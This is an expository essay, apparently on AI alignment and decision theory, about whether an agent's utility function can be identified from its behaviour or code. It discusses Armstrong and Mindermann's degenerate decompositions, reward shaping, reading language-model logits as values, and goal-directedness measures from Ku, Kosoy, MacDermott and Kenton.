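The first row of the table looks like a better explanation than the others, but it can't be much simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose the shortest program for a sensible planner and reward function has a million bits. A few extra instructions turn it into a program for the indifferent pair: apply the planner to the rewards, keep the resulting policy, wrap it in a planner that ignores its input, and set the rewards to zero. If these instructions take 200 bits, the shortest program for the indifferent pair has at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar instructions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so no decomposition can be more than slightly simpler than these degenerate ones.

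Flipping the signs of a sensible pair, or flipping them back, also takes only a few instructions, so the pair and its opposite are almost equally complex.

All this holds for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, and there is no agreed test of which languages are reasonable. Counting running time as well as length does not give the sensible pair an advantage. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner would normally have to run the policy once for each action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that detects when a reward function merely encodes a policy, and then runs that policy once.

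These proofs do not show whether sensible decompositions are much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are, but only as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". They argue mainly that a sensible decomposition of a human has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the reason this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about risk, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument.

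Disagreement on its own adds little complexity, since picking one of a thousand sensible decompositions takes only about ten bits. The conjecture requires a great many independent choices, and the details of biases are better evidence for that. The sign-flipped pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false and sensible decompositions are short, because a preference for short descriptions would still not determine whether somebody wants money or wants to get rid of it.

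### Alice's poker program

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who can read the agent's code. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. This would make sense if she wants money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or if she wants Bob romantically, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

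Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Both call in this hand, but a reader of the code can see which Alice wants money and which wants Bob. They stress that this works only if names such as "P_win" mean what they seem to mean.

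Without the names, the second program contains a number that falls as Bob becomes more confident, and Alice calls when the number is low. If the number is her estimated chance of winning, she is trying to lose. But it could be her estimated chance of losing, in which case she wants money and thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff. Checking whether confident players at this table have strong hands would show which reading is right only if we also assumed that Alice's beliefs about this are roughly correct, which is an assumption about her rationality.

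The code gives stronger evidence against some of the degenerate pairs. If the payment for exiting room A is 9 instead of 10, the two-room program goes Right, whereas an indifferent planner's choice would not depend on the payment. Anyone defending the indifferent reading would have to count the payment table as part of the planner, much like redrawing the boxes in Armstrong's diagrams.

The sign-flipped reading is harder to dismiss. Engineers often write programs that minimize a quantity, and a version of the two-room program could store −10 for the exit of A and pick the lowest total. We would say that low numbers are good in this program because it picks them. That convention is reasonable, but it assumes that the program does not always pick the worst option for its own goal.

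### Rewards and values

An agent's behaviour does not determine its rewards, even if everyone agrees that it plans perfectly and agrees on the rules of its environment. Computer scientists studied when different rewards lead to the same behaviour because they wanted to speed up learning by giving bonus rewards for progress. In lecture slides on the main theorem, Klassen (2016) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

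Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the bonuses that cannot mislead an agent in this way. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount (0.9 in the two-room program). The sum of these bonuses along a path telescopes, so that after discounting every policy gets the same total from them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a circle can still earn positive bonuses. The guarantee is that circling cannot raise the total.

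The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action under perfect planning:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent with rewards R + F, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state should be 0.

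Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, for any other bonus there is some environment and set of rewards where no policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. For example, a plain bonus of 1 for going Right in the two-room program raises Q(Right) to 9.5 and changes the move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

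The potential can be any function of the state, including the value function. In the two-room program, using the value function gives a potential of 9 for Start, 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 once the counter has left the building.

| Step | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at Start | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Right at Start | 4 | 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Exit from A | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
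| Exit from B | 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |

A greedy planner now chooses Left because 0 is more than −0.5, and with these rewards it would gain nothing by planning further ahead. Klassen points out that the new value function is 0 everywhere, which would make learning easy. Programmers therefore have a good reason to put an estimate of future value into the rewards. In one experiment in Klassen's slides, the potential of each square in a grid was minus the estimated number of steps to the goal.

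The utilities of the complete routes all shift down by 9, from 9 and 8.5 to 0 and −0.5, but the rewards now fall at different points along the routes. If A instead has a potential of 10 and everything else has 0, the routes keep their original utilities of 9 and 8.5, but the program earns 9 for entering room A and nothing for leaving it. With the original rewards, entering A was worthwhile only because of the reward for leaving it. In Schwarz's terms, being in A has gone from a derived desire to a basic one, without any change in behaviour.

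Changing the building can reveal some of these substitutions. Suppose somebody bricks up the exit of A and updates the program's map, so that the counter would stay in A forever and earn nothing. The original program would go Right, since Q(Left) is now 0. With the new rewards from the table, a planner that looks ahead would count a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for every step spent in A. These add up to −10 after discounting, so Q(Left) is −9 and the program still goes Right. The greedy planner would compare 0 with −0.5, as before, and go Left into the dead end. Replacing the rewards alone preserves the program's choices in any building, so no experiment of this kind would reveal it, whereas replacing the planner as well preserves them only in the building for which somebody calculated the values.

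Someone with access to the programs can also tell them apart by changing the discount. If we lower it from 0.9 to 0.7 and leave everything else alone, the original program switches to Right, while the program with the new rewards keeps going Left. Reading the table of rewards would also work, since the original program stores 0, 4, 10 and 5, and the other stores 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.

Finding the number in the reward table does not fully settle whether it is a desire or a belief. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learning programs. One starts with estimates of 0 and receives the bonuses. The other receives no bonuses, but its initial estimate for every action in a state is that state's potential. The potential looks like a desire in the first program and like a prior belief in the second. Suppose each program tries going Right in the two-room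 building and moves its estimate halfway towards what it has just experienced. With the value function as the potential, the first program's estimate falls from 0 to −0.25 and the second's from 9 to 8.75. Wiewiora proves that the two programs make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably.

### Language models as value functions

Many programs choose at random but favour actions with higher values. A common rule, called softmax, gives each action the probability

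π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Here β controls the randomness, and V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the two-room program would go Left 62% of the time and Right 38%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.47 and −0.97, which differ by 0.5, as do the values 9 and 8.5. Anyone who knows the probabilities and β can therefore recover the values in each state, except for an unknown constant added to all the values in that state.

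*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, the logits have the same form as values. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal value function for some reward function. Since this is true of any logits, it would also be true of a network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a particular model has goals.

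The unknown number for each state is another case of potential shaping. Logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 103 and 101, 88% and 12%. If we read the logits as values, the rest of the text is worth 100 more with the second pair, so the reward for the preceding token has to be 100 lower to compensate.

A developer can get the missing number from the model's actual logits, but training a model to predict text gives no reason for that number to be right. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a model's initial logits only have to reflect the differences between actions, and that the state value they imply can be arbitrarily inaccurate. Its method therefore trains the logits further, as values. *ShiQ* reports that applying the usual updates for learning values directly to a language model's logits is ineffective.

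Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, nevertheless extract a reward from the logits, with α in the role of β:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole response, the V terms cancel except the one for the prompt, so the total reward is α times the response's log-probability, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. This is a graded version of the greedy decomposition, in which the agent gets 1 for whatever it does anyway. Li and colleagues accept that nobody could recover the true reward even from complete knowledge of an expert's policy. They give guarantees about comparisons between responses, assuming that the people who wrote the training text chose optimally, with some randomness, for a hidden reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists near-optimal demonstrations among the conditions for the result. Near-optimality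 is an assumption about the writers' planner, the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann say we have to add.

The extracted reward is still useful, so the probabilities do contain information about quality. On RM-Bench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, Li and colleagues got 70.2% right with a 7-billion-parameter model and no extra training. The best specially trained judge in their comparison got 70.1%. They also trained a mathematics model on its own extracted reward, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

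It is less clear that this information is a preference of the model's own. When Li and colleagues prompted the model to judge as an academic would, its judgments matched academic preferences 76.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% under a prompt for entertainment. This looks more like an ability to predict what different readers would like than a single goal.

The extracted reward also explains the behaviour only with the right planner. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, rewarded models for writing text to which they already assigned high probability. The models' writing became more formulaic, although it still improved slightly on most benchmarks (from 83.1 to 84.5 on one test of long texts). Log-probabilities explain the original model's behaviour if it chooses by softmax, but a planner that maximizes the same reward at each step always picks the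 most likely token. With such a planner, the randomizing two-room program would likewise go Left every time instead of 62% of the time. Anyone who extracts the reward therefore has to decide on the planner first.

Reading probabilities as rewards makes more sense when the model was trained on preferences. In direct preference optimization, people choose between pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred ones more probable relative to the others. The implied reward for a token is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Rafailov and colleagues inserted a false salary and a false job title into a summary of a post about a job offer, and the implied rewards distinguished the false words from the rest. The researchers also searched for the responses that the model considered most probable. When the search considered five candidates at a time, the model's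 summaries beat human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Wider searches gave longer and worse summaries, as often happens when a system optimizes an imperfect reward too strongly. The logits behave like a learned reward here because of how the model was trained.

### Utilities and credences

Up to this point the rules of the environment were common ground. But agents act on their own credences, and an observer who has to infer both credences and utilities can trade one against the other. Suppose somebody is deciding whether to take an umbrella:

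| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reading:** credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Second reading:** credence | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Expected utility depends only on the products of credences and utilities. The second reading multiplies the credence in rain by 1.5 and divides the utility of every rainy outcome by 1.5. It also halves the credence in dry weather and doubles the utility of every dry outcome. Every act therefore keeps the same expected utility, so offering the person more options of the same kind would not help distinguish the two readings.

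Watching how the person responds to evidence doesn't reveal their credences. Suppose the person sees a clear sky, which has a probability of 0.2 if it is going to rain and 0.8 if it isn't. On the first reading, the credence in rain falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The expected utilities become 4.4 with the umbrella and 6.4 without it, so the person leaves it at home. On the second reading, the credence in rain falls from 0.75 to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.2), or about 0.43, and the expected utilities become 6.29 and 9.14. Both are 1.43 times the figures on the first reading, so the person again leaves the umbrella at home. The same thing happens with any evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the products of credence and utility by the same probabilities on both readings, then rescales all the products on each reading by one positive number.

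The difference between the two readings matters to someone who wants to help the person. Suppose a good forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, and an adviser combines this with the person's utilities. On the first reading, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5.2 and leaving it has 3.2. On the second, taking it has 5.6 and leaving it has 6.4. Both readings fit everything the person does, but they lead to opposite advice. Doctors face the same difficulty when they combine their own probabilities with a patient's utilities.

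Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem derives credences and utilities from preferences, assumed that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. This seems to hold for a pound. On the second reading, a pound would be worth three times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one, which seems a good reason to prefer the first reading. But the value of money sometimes does depend on the state. In health insurance, for example, it can depend on whether the person is ill.

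It is also not obvious which outcomes to treat as having constant utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving £1 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry, and a voucher buys £3 worth of goods on a rainy day and £1 worth on a dry one. The person's credence in rain is 0.5 if a pound has the same utility whatever the weather, but 0.75 if the voucher does. Savage's axioms about preferences allow either assumption, so the credences are unique only once one has been chosen. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

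Choices among actions that change the chance of rain can also sometimes separate the two, as can departures from plain averaging. For instance, if people judge each act by its worst expected utility over a range of credences, their choices can reveal those credences under certain conditions, even when utilities depend on the state.

A different framework, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, doesn't need constant outcomes. Agents have a credence and a desirability for each proposition, including propositions about their own acts. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by credence. But Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that preferences in this framework do not determine a single probability function either. Here are two readings of somebody's preferences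 about the weather:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credence | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First desirability | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second credence | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Second desirability | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Both readings give the same ranking of all combinations. "No rain" has a desirability of 0.33 on the first reading and 0.29 on the second, "rain or sun" has 0 on both, and "no sun" has −0.33 and −0.40. But rain and sun are equally likely on the first reading, while sun is three times as likely as rain on the second, which describes an optimist who likes sun only moderately and dreads rain. Requiring each outcome to have one fixed utility would not exclude the second reading, since each kind of weather already has a single desirability. Learning that it will not rain would not distinguish the readings either, because it removes the same possibilities from both.

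### Where the program keeps its numbers

The main reply to all these proofs is that they compare only behaviour, and two programs that behave the same can work differently. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes a similar point about minds, that several formal theories can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* goes further and suggests that the best explanation of a person's preferences is that the credences and utilities in a representation theorem are the actual beliefs and desires behind them. These theorems often allow several sets of credences and utilities, so this explanation needs a reason for choosing one. If we know the program, we can look for that reason in the numbers it stores and the order in which it calculates them.

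Suppose an umbrella program stores 0.5 and 0.5 in one place, and 6, 4, 0 and 8 in another. When evidence comes in, the program multiplies each number in the first set by the probability of the evidence given the corresponding weather, rescales the results to add up to 1, and leaves the second set alone. On the second reading, the "real" credence in rain is the stored 0.5 multiplied by 1.5, and the "real" utility is the stored 6 divided by 1.5. The program never does this multiplication or division, which is a good reason to prefer the first reading, though the argument assumes that the credences are the numbers the program updates.

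But another program could store only the products, 3 and 2 for taking the umbrella and 0 and 4 for leaving it. To update on a clear sky, it multiplies the numbers for rain by 0.2 and the numbers for dry weather by 0.8. The totals become 2.2 and 3.2, so it leaves the umbrella, as before. This program always chooses as a Bayesian with either set of credences would, but it has no separate credences or utilities. A reader could factor 3 into 0.5 × 6 or 0.75 × 4, and the code gives no reason to prefer either.

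The order of calculation also helps distinguish rewards from values. In the original two-room program, the value of A comes from the payment at its exit. Changing the payment from 10 to 9 changes the value when the program next calculates it. Overwriting the value with 9 doesn't change the payment, and the program restores the 10 at its next calculation. If a programmer replaced the payments with the shaped rewards, the program would calculate everything else from those rewards, even though somebody had originally derived them from the values. A reader who takes the goal to be whatever the program doesn't calculate from anything else would then conclude that the program's only goal is to avoid going Right.

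## Formal criteria for picking out the utility

If we could find the utility in unlabelled code, we would have much of what we need to find the beliefs too. Suppose we know that the two-room program's utility comes from its payments, but not the probability it assigns to Left leading to room A. We can raise the payment at A's exit, keep the program informed, and note when it switches from Right to Left. If it switches at about 10.56, which is worth 9.5 after discounting, that probability must be 0.8, because 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.5. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this method. If we know an agent's utility, and the agent responds almost optimally to a wide enough range of changes in its environment, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects that utility. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores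 such a model. If we don't know the utility, many combinations of model and goal fit the behaviour.

Researchers have proposed several criteria that might supply the utility.

### Slow change

Armstrong's condition is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. Armstrong tentatively suggests making this precise by measuring information, so that observations should carry less information about the contents of the "preferences" module than about those of the "beliefs" module. An ideal agent's preferences would not respond to observations at all, but Armstrong asks only for a difference of degree, because in a real brain one stray neuron, or memory shared by two modules, would break a strict rule.

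Suppose somebody swaps rooms A and B on random days, and a sign at Start shows which one is behind the left door. The sign carries one bit of information about the program's map and none about its payments. The condition therefore sensibly counts the map among the beliefs and the payments among the preferences, but it also counts the discount among the preferences, because the discount never changes either.

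Now suppose the map is permanently fixed and the program's rewards vary. The exit of A provides water, and the program assigns it a reward of 10 when a sensor reports thirst and 6 when it doesn't. Q(Left) is then 9 or 5.4, against 8.5 for Right, so the program goes Left only when the sensor reports thirst. If that happens half the time, the sensor carries one bit of information about the rewards and none about the map. Under the condition, the rewards now count as beliefs and the map as the preferences.

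Anything that changes with observations can be rewritten as a fixed rule plus a record of the observations, so what stays fixed depends on where the reader draws the boundaries of the modules. It seems sensible to treat the preference as a fixed rule, "10 for water when thirsty, 6 otherwise", and the sensor reading as a belief about the program's own state. The map in the first example can be treated in the same way, as a fixed rule that takes the sign as input and gives the room behind the left door.

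The formal model of an agent in *Math for AI safety* also keeps the agent's account of how the world works fixed, along with its utility. Only the agent's belief about the current state changes. But an agent that is unsure how the world works can treat the unknown rules as part of the hidden state, and then its beliefs about those rules also change.

Measuring information helps with one awkward case from chess, Stockfish's random draw score. This score changes thousands of times in a search, but observations don't cause the changes, so the changes wouldn't disqualify it as a preference. KataGo's utility is harder to classify because it includes a forecast of the game score, which depends on the board position.

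### Short descriptions

The shortest description of what the two-room program does is the version with two instructions, which contains no utility function. Describing a program by its goal saves more space in larger buildings. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with four doors each, and its map doesn't count toward the length of any description. A list of which door to take in each room needs 2 bits per room, or 2,000 bits. A route-finding procedure might take 500 bits, plus 10 to name the destination. If the destination changes, only those 10 bits change, while the list may need rewriting throughout.

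The commenter who used the hockey example to defend modular code against Armstrong had this kind of saving in mind. The commenter also argued that the notion of preferences helps us predict how people will change their plans when they learn something new, and should help an AI for the same reason.

Armstrong's reply, that the split with the shortest description need not isolate the preferences, applies to the large building too, even if the commenter is right about how short code looks. Brevity does produce a separate 10-bit module for the goal room, but it doesn't determine whether that module is the preferences. We could call all 510 bits the planner and add an empty reward function, or flip the signs of both the planner and the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that either change makes the description at most slightly longer.

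Choosing the shortest code can also merge a preference with a belief. Suppose the two-room program discounts by 0.9 to represent impatience and also assigns a 10% chance to each room collapsing before the counter can leave. It should multiply the exit payments by 0.9 twice, which gives 8.1 for Left and 8.05 for Right. Shorter code would multiply by 0.81 once, losing the original program's distinction between the two numbers and their separate uses.

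### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI, which looks for a brain's decision algorithm, adds a condition about rationality. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* requires the algorithm to be isomorphic to the brain's causal processes, to compress the brain's behaviour as well as possible, and to maximize "charity", which in philosophy means interpreting someone as being as reasonable as the evidence allows.

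Ku's later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, spells out these conditions. A candidate must have the mathematical form of a decision algorithm. It also needs an implementation function, which translates brain states into the algorithm's states. From any brain state, letting the brain run and then translating must lead to the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the candidates that pass, Ku prefers those that compress the brain's causal workings well, have coherent probabilities, choose suitable means to their ends, and are "ambitious", meaning that they explain as much of the brain as possible.

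The form therefore includes a place for the utility before anyone looks at a brain, and whatever the implementation function translates into that place is the utility. One commenter asked what utility consists of here, suggesting happiness, money or the avoidance of prediction errors as possibilities. Ku answered that the theory gives a method for identifying the relevant utility functions without assuming what they contain in humans.

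Elsewhere Ku says the search aims for explanations that are isomorphic, coherent, instrumentally rational and parsimonious, so charity seems to consist mainly of coherence and instrumental rationality. In the two-room program, the reading with the payments as the utility passes all the conditions. The sign-flipped reading follows the program's steps equally well and is almost as short, so brevity could not rule it out. Charity does, because the reading describes an agent that always picks the worst option.

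Charity doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, though. If every outcome has a utility of 0, every act is a best act, so the agent counts as perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that regret is zero on this reading, and also on the greedy one, where the agent gets 1 for whatever it does. A rule that scored readings only on rationality would rank both above a realistic account of a person who makes mistakes, so Ku's other conditions have to exclude them. The indifferent reading isn't ambitious, because it gives the program's payments, map and discount no role as beliefs or preferences. The greedy reading needs rewards that the program doesn't store, so the implementation function would have to calculate them, which makes the whole explanation longer.

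Charity can also lead us to mistake a fault in the planner for a preference. Take the version of the program with a greedy planner, which goes Right because 4 is more than 0. It may be a short-sighted planner that loses half a point by its own standards, or an agent that cares only about the next payment and makes no mistake. Charity leads us to choose the second reading. Economists apply charity fully when they infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people who fail to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

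Ku has an answer for humans, who also make decisions about what to value and how to decide. The outline assigns them a higher-order utility function for these decisions. A person's rational utility function is the one that the brain's decision algorithm would arrive at by making these decisions better, without unrelated distortions. For example, somebody who acts impatiently might have higher-order standards that reject impatience. The commenter objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. But the only way to find out which part of the brain holds those standards is to apply the same conditions again, including charity. The two-room program has no higher-order part, so Ku's answer adds nothing to what charity can establish about whether the program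 is impatient or short-sighted.

Another gap in the early version of the theory was that its utility functions only ranked outcomes. In the two-room program with uncertain doors, Left-then-A ranks first, Right-then-B second and Left-then-B third. Whether an 80% chance of the best route justifies the risk depends on how far apart the three are in utility, which the ranking doesn't show. When asked about a sure middling outcome versus a gamble between the best and the worst, Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to rank gambles as well.

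Ku wrote the whole procedure as code for an infinitely powerful computer. It examines a brain's responses to all possible inputs and uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate exactly, though Ku says a finite approximation could replace it. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test, and these were generally the easier ones. A more basic difficulty is that the code selects the algorithm that "best satisfies" several conditions. If one candidate compresses the brain better and another makes it more rational, somebody has to decide how much each condition counts, and a causal model of the brain doesn't contain those weights.

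### How well a goal fits the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, approaches the problem by asking how hard it would be to do as well by accident. Let G be a program, π* the policy it follows, and U a utility function. Draw a policy π from some prior distribution over policies. Then

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program by the standard of U, the program is goal-directed towards U to the extent of 10 bits. Kosoy combines this with a preference for simple goals, where K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U:

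Pr[U] ∝ 2^(g(G|U) − K(U))

A utility function thus becomes more probable when it accounts for more bits of good performance than it costs to describe.

In the two-room program only the choice at Start matters, and a random policy goes Left half the time. With the payments as U, g is 1 bit. With the signs flipped, every policy does at least as well as going Left, so g is 0. Kosoy's measure therefore distinguishes a goal from its opposite. But a single choice between two doors gives a g of at most 1 bit, so the program does too little for its behaviour to be evidence of a goal. If describing the payments takes 16 bits and describing a constant utility takes 2, the constant is 2¹³, or about 8,000, times as probable.

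In the building with 1,000 rooms, a random policy picks the right door everywhere with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ (assuming that one door is best in each room), so the goal-room utility scores 2,000 bits and takes only about 10 to describe. A commenter pointed out that the utility "1 for behaving exactly like this program, 0 otherwise" also scores 2,000 bits, and could beat the goal-room utility if the program makes many mistakes. The remedy is to draw the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. The program's own policy, which takes 510 bits to describe, is then drawn with a probability of around 2⁻⁵¹⁰, so no utility can score much more than 510 bits. The exact-copy utility takes about as many bits to describe as it scores, while the goal-room utility can still score far more than its description takes.

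An earlier definition of Kosoy's included the agent's beliefs and the cost of computation. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and beliefs ζ satisfy the following for every policy π′ that does at least as well by them:

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + (cost of ζ) + g

C counts the length of a program and the logarithm of the resources it uses, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n bits of program. Minimax for chess is a short program with an enormous running time. Trying Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play would add about 400 bits if running time were the only resource counted. Perfect chess could therefore score well, whereas perfect play in the two-room building scores close to zero because it takes almost no computation.

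Both definitions apply to the policy and do not identify any part of the program, so the original two-room program, the one with shaped rewards and the one with two instructions all get the same score. Kosoy conjectured that for a sufficiently intelligent policy, any two pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit it would recommend nearly equivalent behaviour, but later thought the formal statement was probably false, though a variant might hold. Another researcher pointed out that even if the conjecture were true, it would not pick out a single utility function. Kosoy's aim, however, was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown utility, and a best-fitting description may be enough for that.

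MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead test a utility function by how well it predicts choices. They assume that an agent with utility U chooses by softmax, find the amount of randomness that best predicts the agent's choices, and measure how much better the resulting predictions are than a uniform guess. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The two-room program also scores 0.69 for its payments, and the randomizing version, which goes Left 62% of the time, scores about 0.03.

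This measure gives the sign-flipped payments the same 0.69, because a policy that reliably does badly is as predictable as one that reliably does well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random. They also prove that if a choice affects a later variable only through an intermediate one, the agent always looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the later one. The counter's choice of door affects the exit payment only through the room, so on this measure the program is at least as goal-directed towards the room as towards the payment.

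One of their experiments shows how the best-fitting utility can differ from the reward that produced the behaviour. They calculated optimal policies for a grid with a cliff, while expanding the goal area from one square to four along each of two edges. As the goal got easier to reach, the score for the true reward fell. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those were rewarded.

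Fit also depends on the agent's ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that has a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks the capability. The greedy version of the two-room program stores a payment of 10 for A's exit and never collects it. Kosoy's measure gives this version 0 bits for its own payments, while MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it 0.69, the same as it gives the program that collects them.

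### Changing the consequences

An experimenter can separate means from ends by changing what the actions lead to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They use this to find the variables an agent cares about for their own sake. A variable W passes if two things hold:

1. The agent changes its policy when the experimenter changes how W comes about, even after the experimenter has cut all of W's further effects.
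2. The agent stops doing so once its own action has no effects.

In the two-room building, the room comes first. If we swap the rooms and update the map, Q(Left) is 4.5 and Q(Right) is 13, so the program switches to Right. But if both exits pay 10, whatever the room, Q(Left) is 9 and Q(Right) is 13 both before and after the swap, so the program chooses Right each time. The room therefore matters only as a means. Lowering the payment at A's exit from 10 to 9 also changes the program's move, and the payment has no further effects to cut. If both doors lead to the same room and earn the same points, changing the payment does not change the policy, so the payment passes.

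This result is better than any measure of fit gave, and the experimenter gets it without presupposing which variable is the goal. But it depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the causal diagram contains the rooms but not the payments, nothing lies downstream of the room, so the room passes and a derived desire is mistaken for a basic one. The two conditions also require only a response, so an agent that always chose the lowest total would give the same result. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but the proof assumes that agents maximize expected utility after every change, an assumption that would also determine the sign of the utility.

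A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if somebody rewired the heater to cool. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained networks the same way, because the weights are fixed after training and only retraining would adapt them. The two-room program that contains only its two instructions likewise passes the test only when counted together with its programmer, and the utility may then be the programmer's.

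### What the program recalculates

With the code, we can apply a similar test to the numbers inside the program. A stored quantity is a source if the program calculates its evaluations from that quantity and doesn't calculate the quantity from anything else. The proposal is that the utility is a source. Psychologists test animals in a related way by making a food unpleasant and watching whether the animal still works for it.

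In the original program the payments are a source, but the value of room A is not, because the program recalculates it after we overwrite it. The map and the discount are sources too. One way to separate the payments from them is to flatten each source in turn and check whether the others still have an effect. If we set all the payments to 0, every Q is 0, and changing the map or the discount has no effect. If we set the discount to 0, or let both doors lead to the same room, the payments at Start still make a difference. Only flattening the payments stops all the other sources from having an effect. To run this test we have to know which numbers are the evaluations. The natural choice is the numbers the program compares just before it acts, but this is an assumption about action selectors.

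Flattening can identify a goal written as a probability distribution, which a reader might mistake for a belief. If the agent considers all observations equally desirable, its map no longer helps it choose between plans of the same length. However, the agents of this kind in *Math for AI safety* also score a plan by how much they expect to learn from it. Flattening doesn't remove this second term, which represents something the agent values for its own sake but calculates from its beliefs.

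*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that agents select their goals using a higher-order objective that depends on their internal state, and it studies expected prediction error as an example. Suppose the two-room program sets its reward at each exit to its expected prediction error there, 10 for A and 5 for B. After some visits it predicts A better, the reward for A drops to 3, and the program goes Right. If we overwrite the 3 with 10, the program restores the 3 at its next calculation. The rewards are now derived and the records behind the program's predictions are a source, so by the test, the utility would be among the program's beliefs. Only the line of code that turns prediction errors into rewards looks like a lasting goal.

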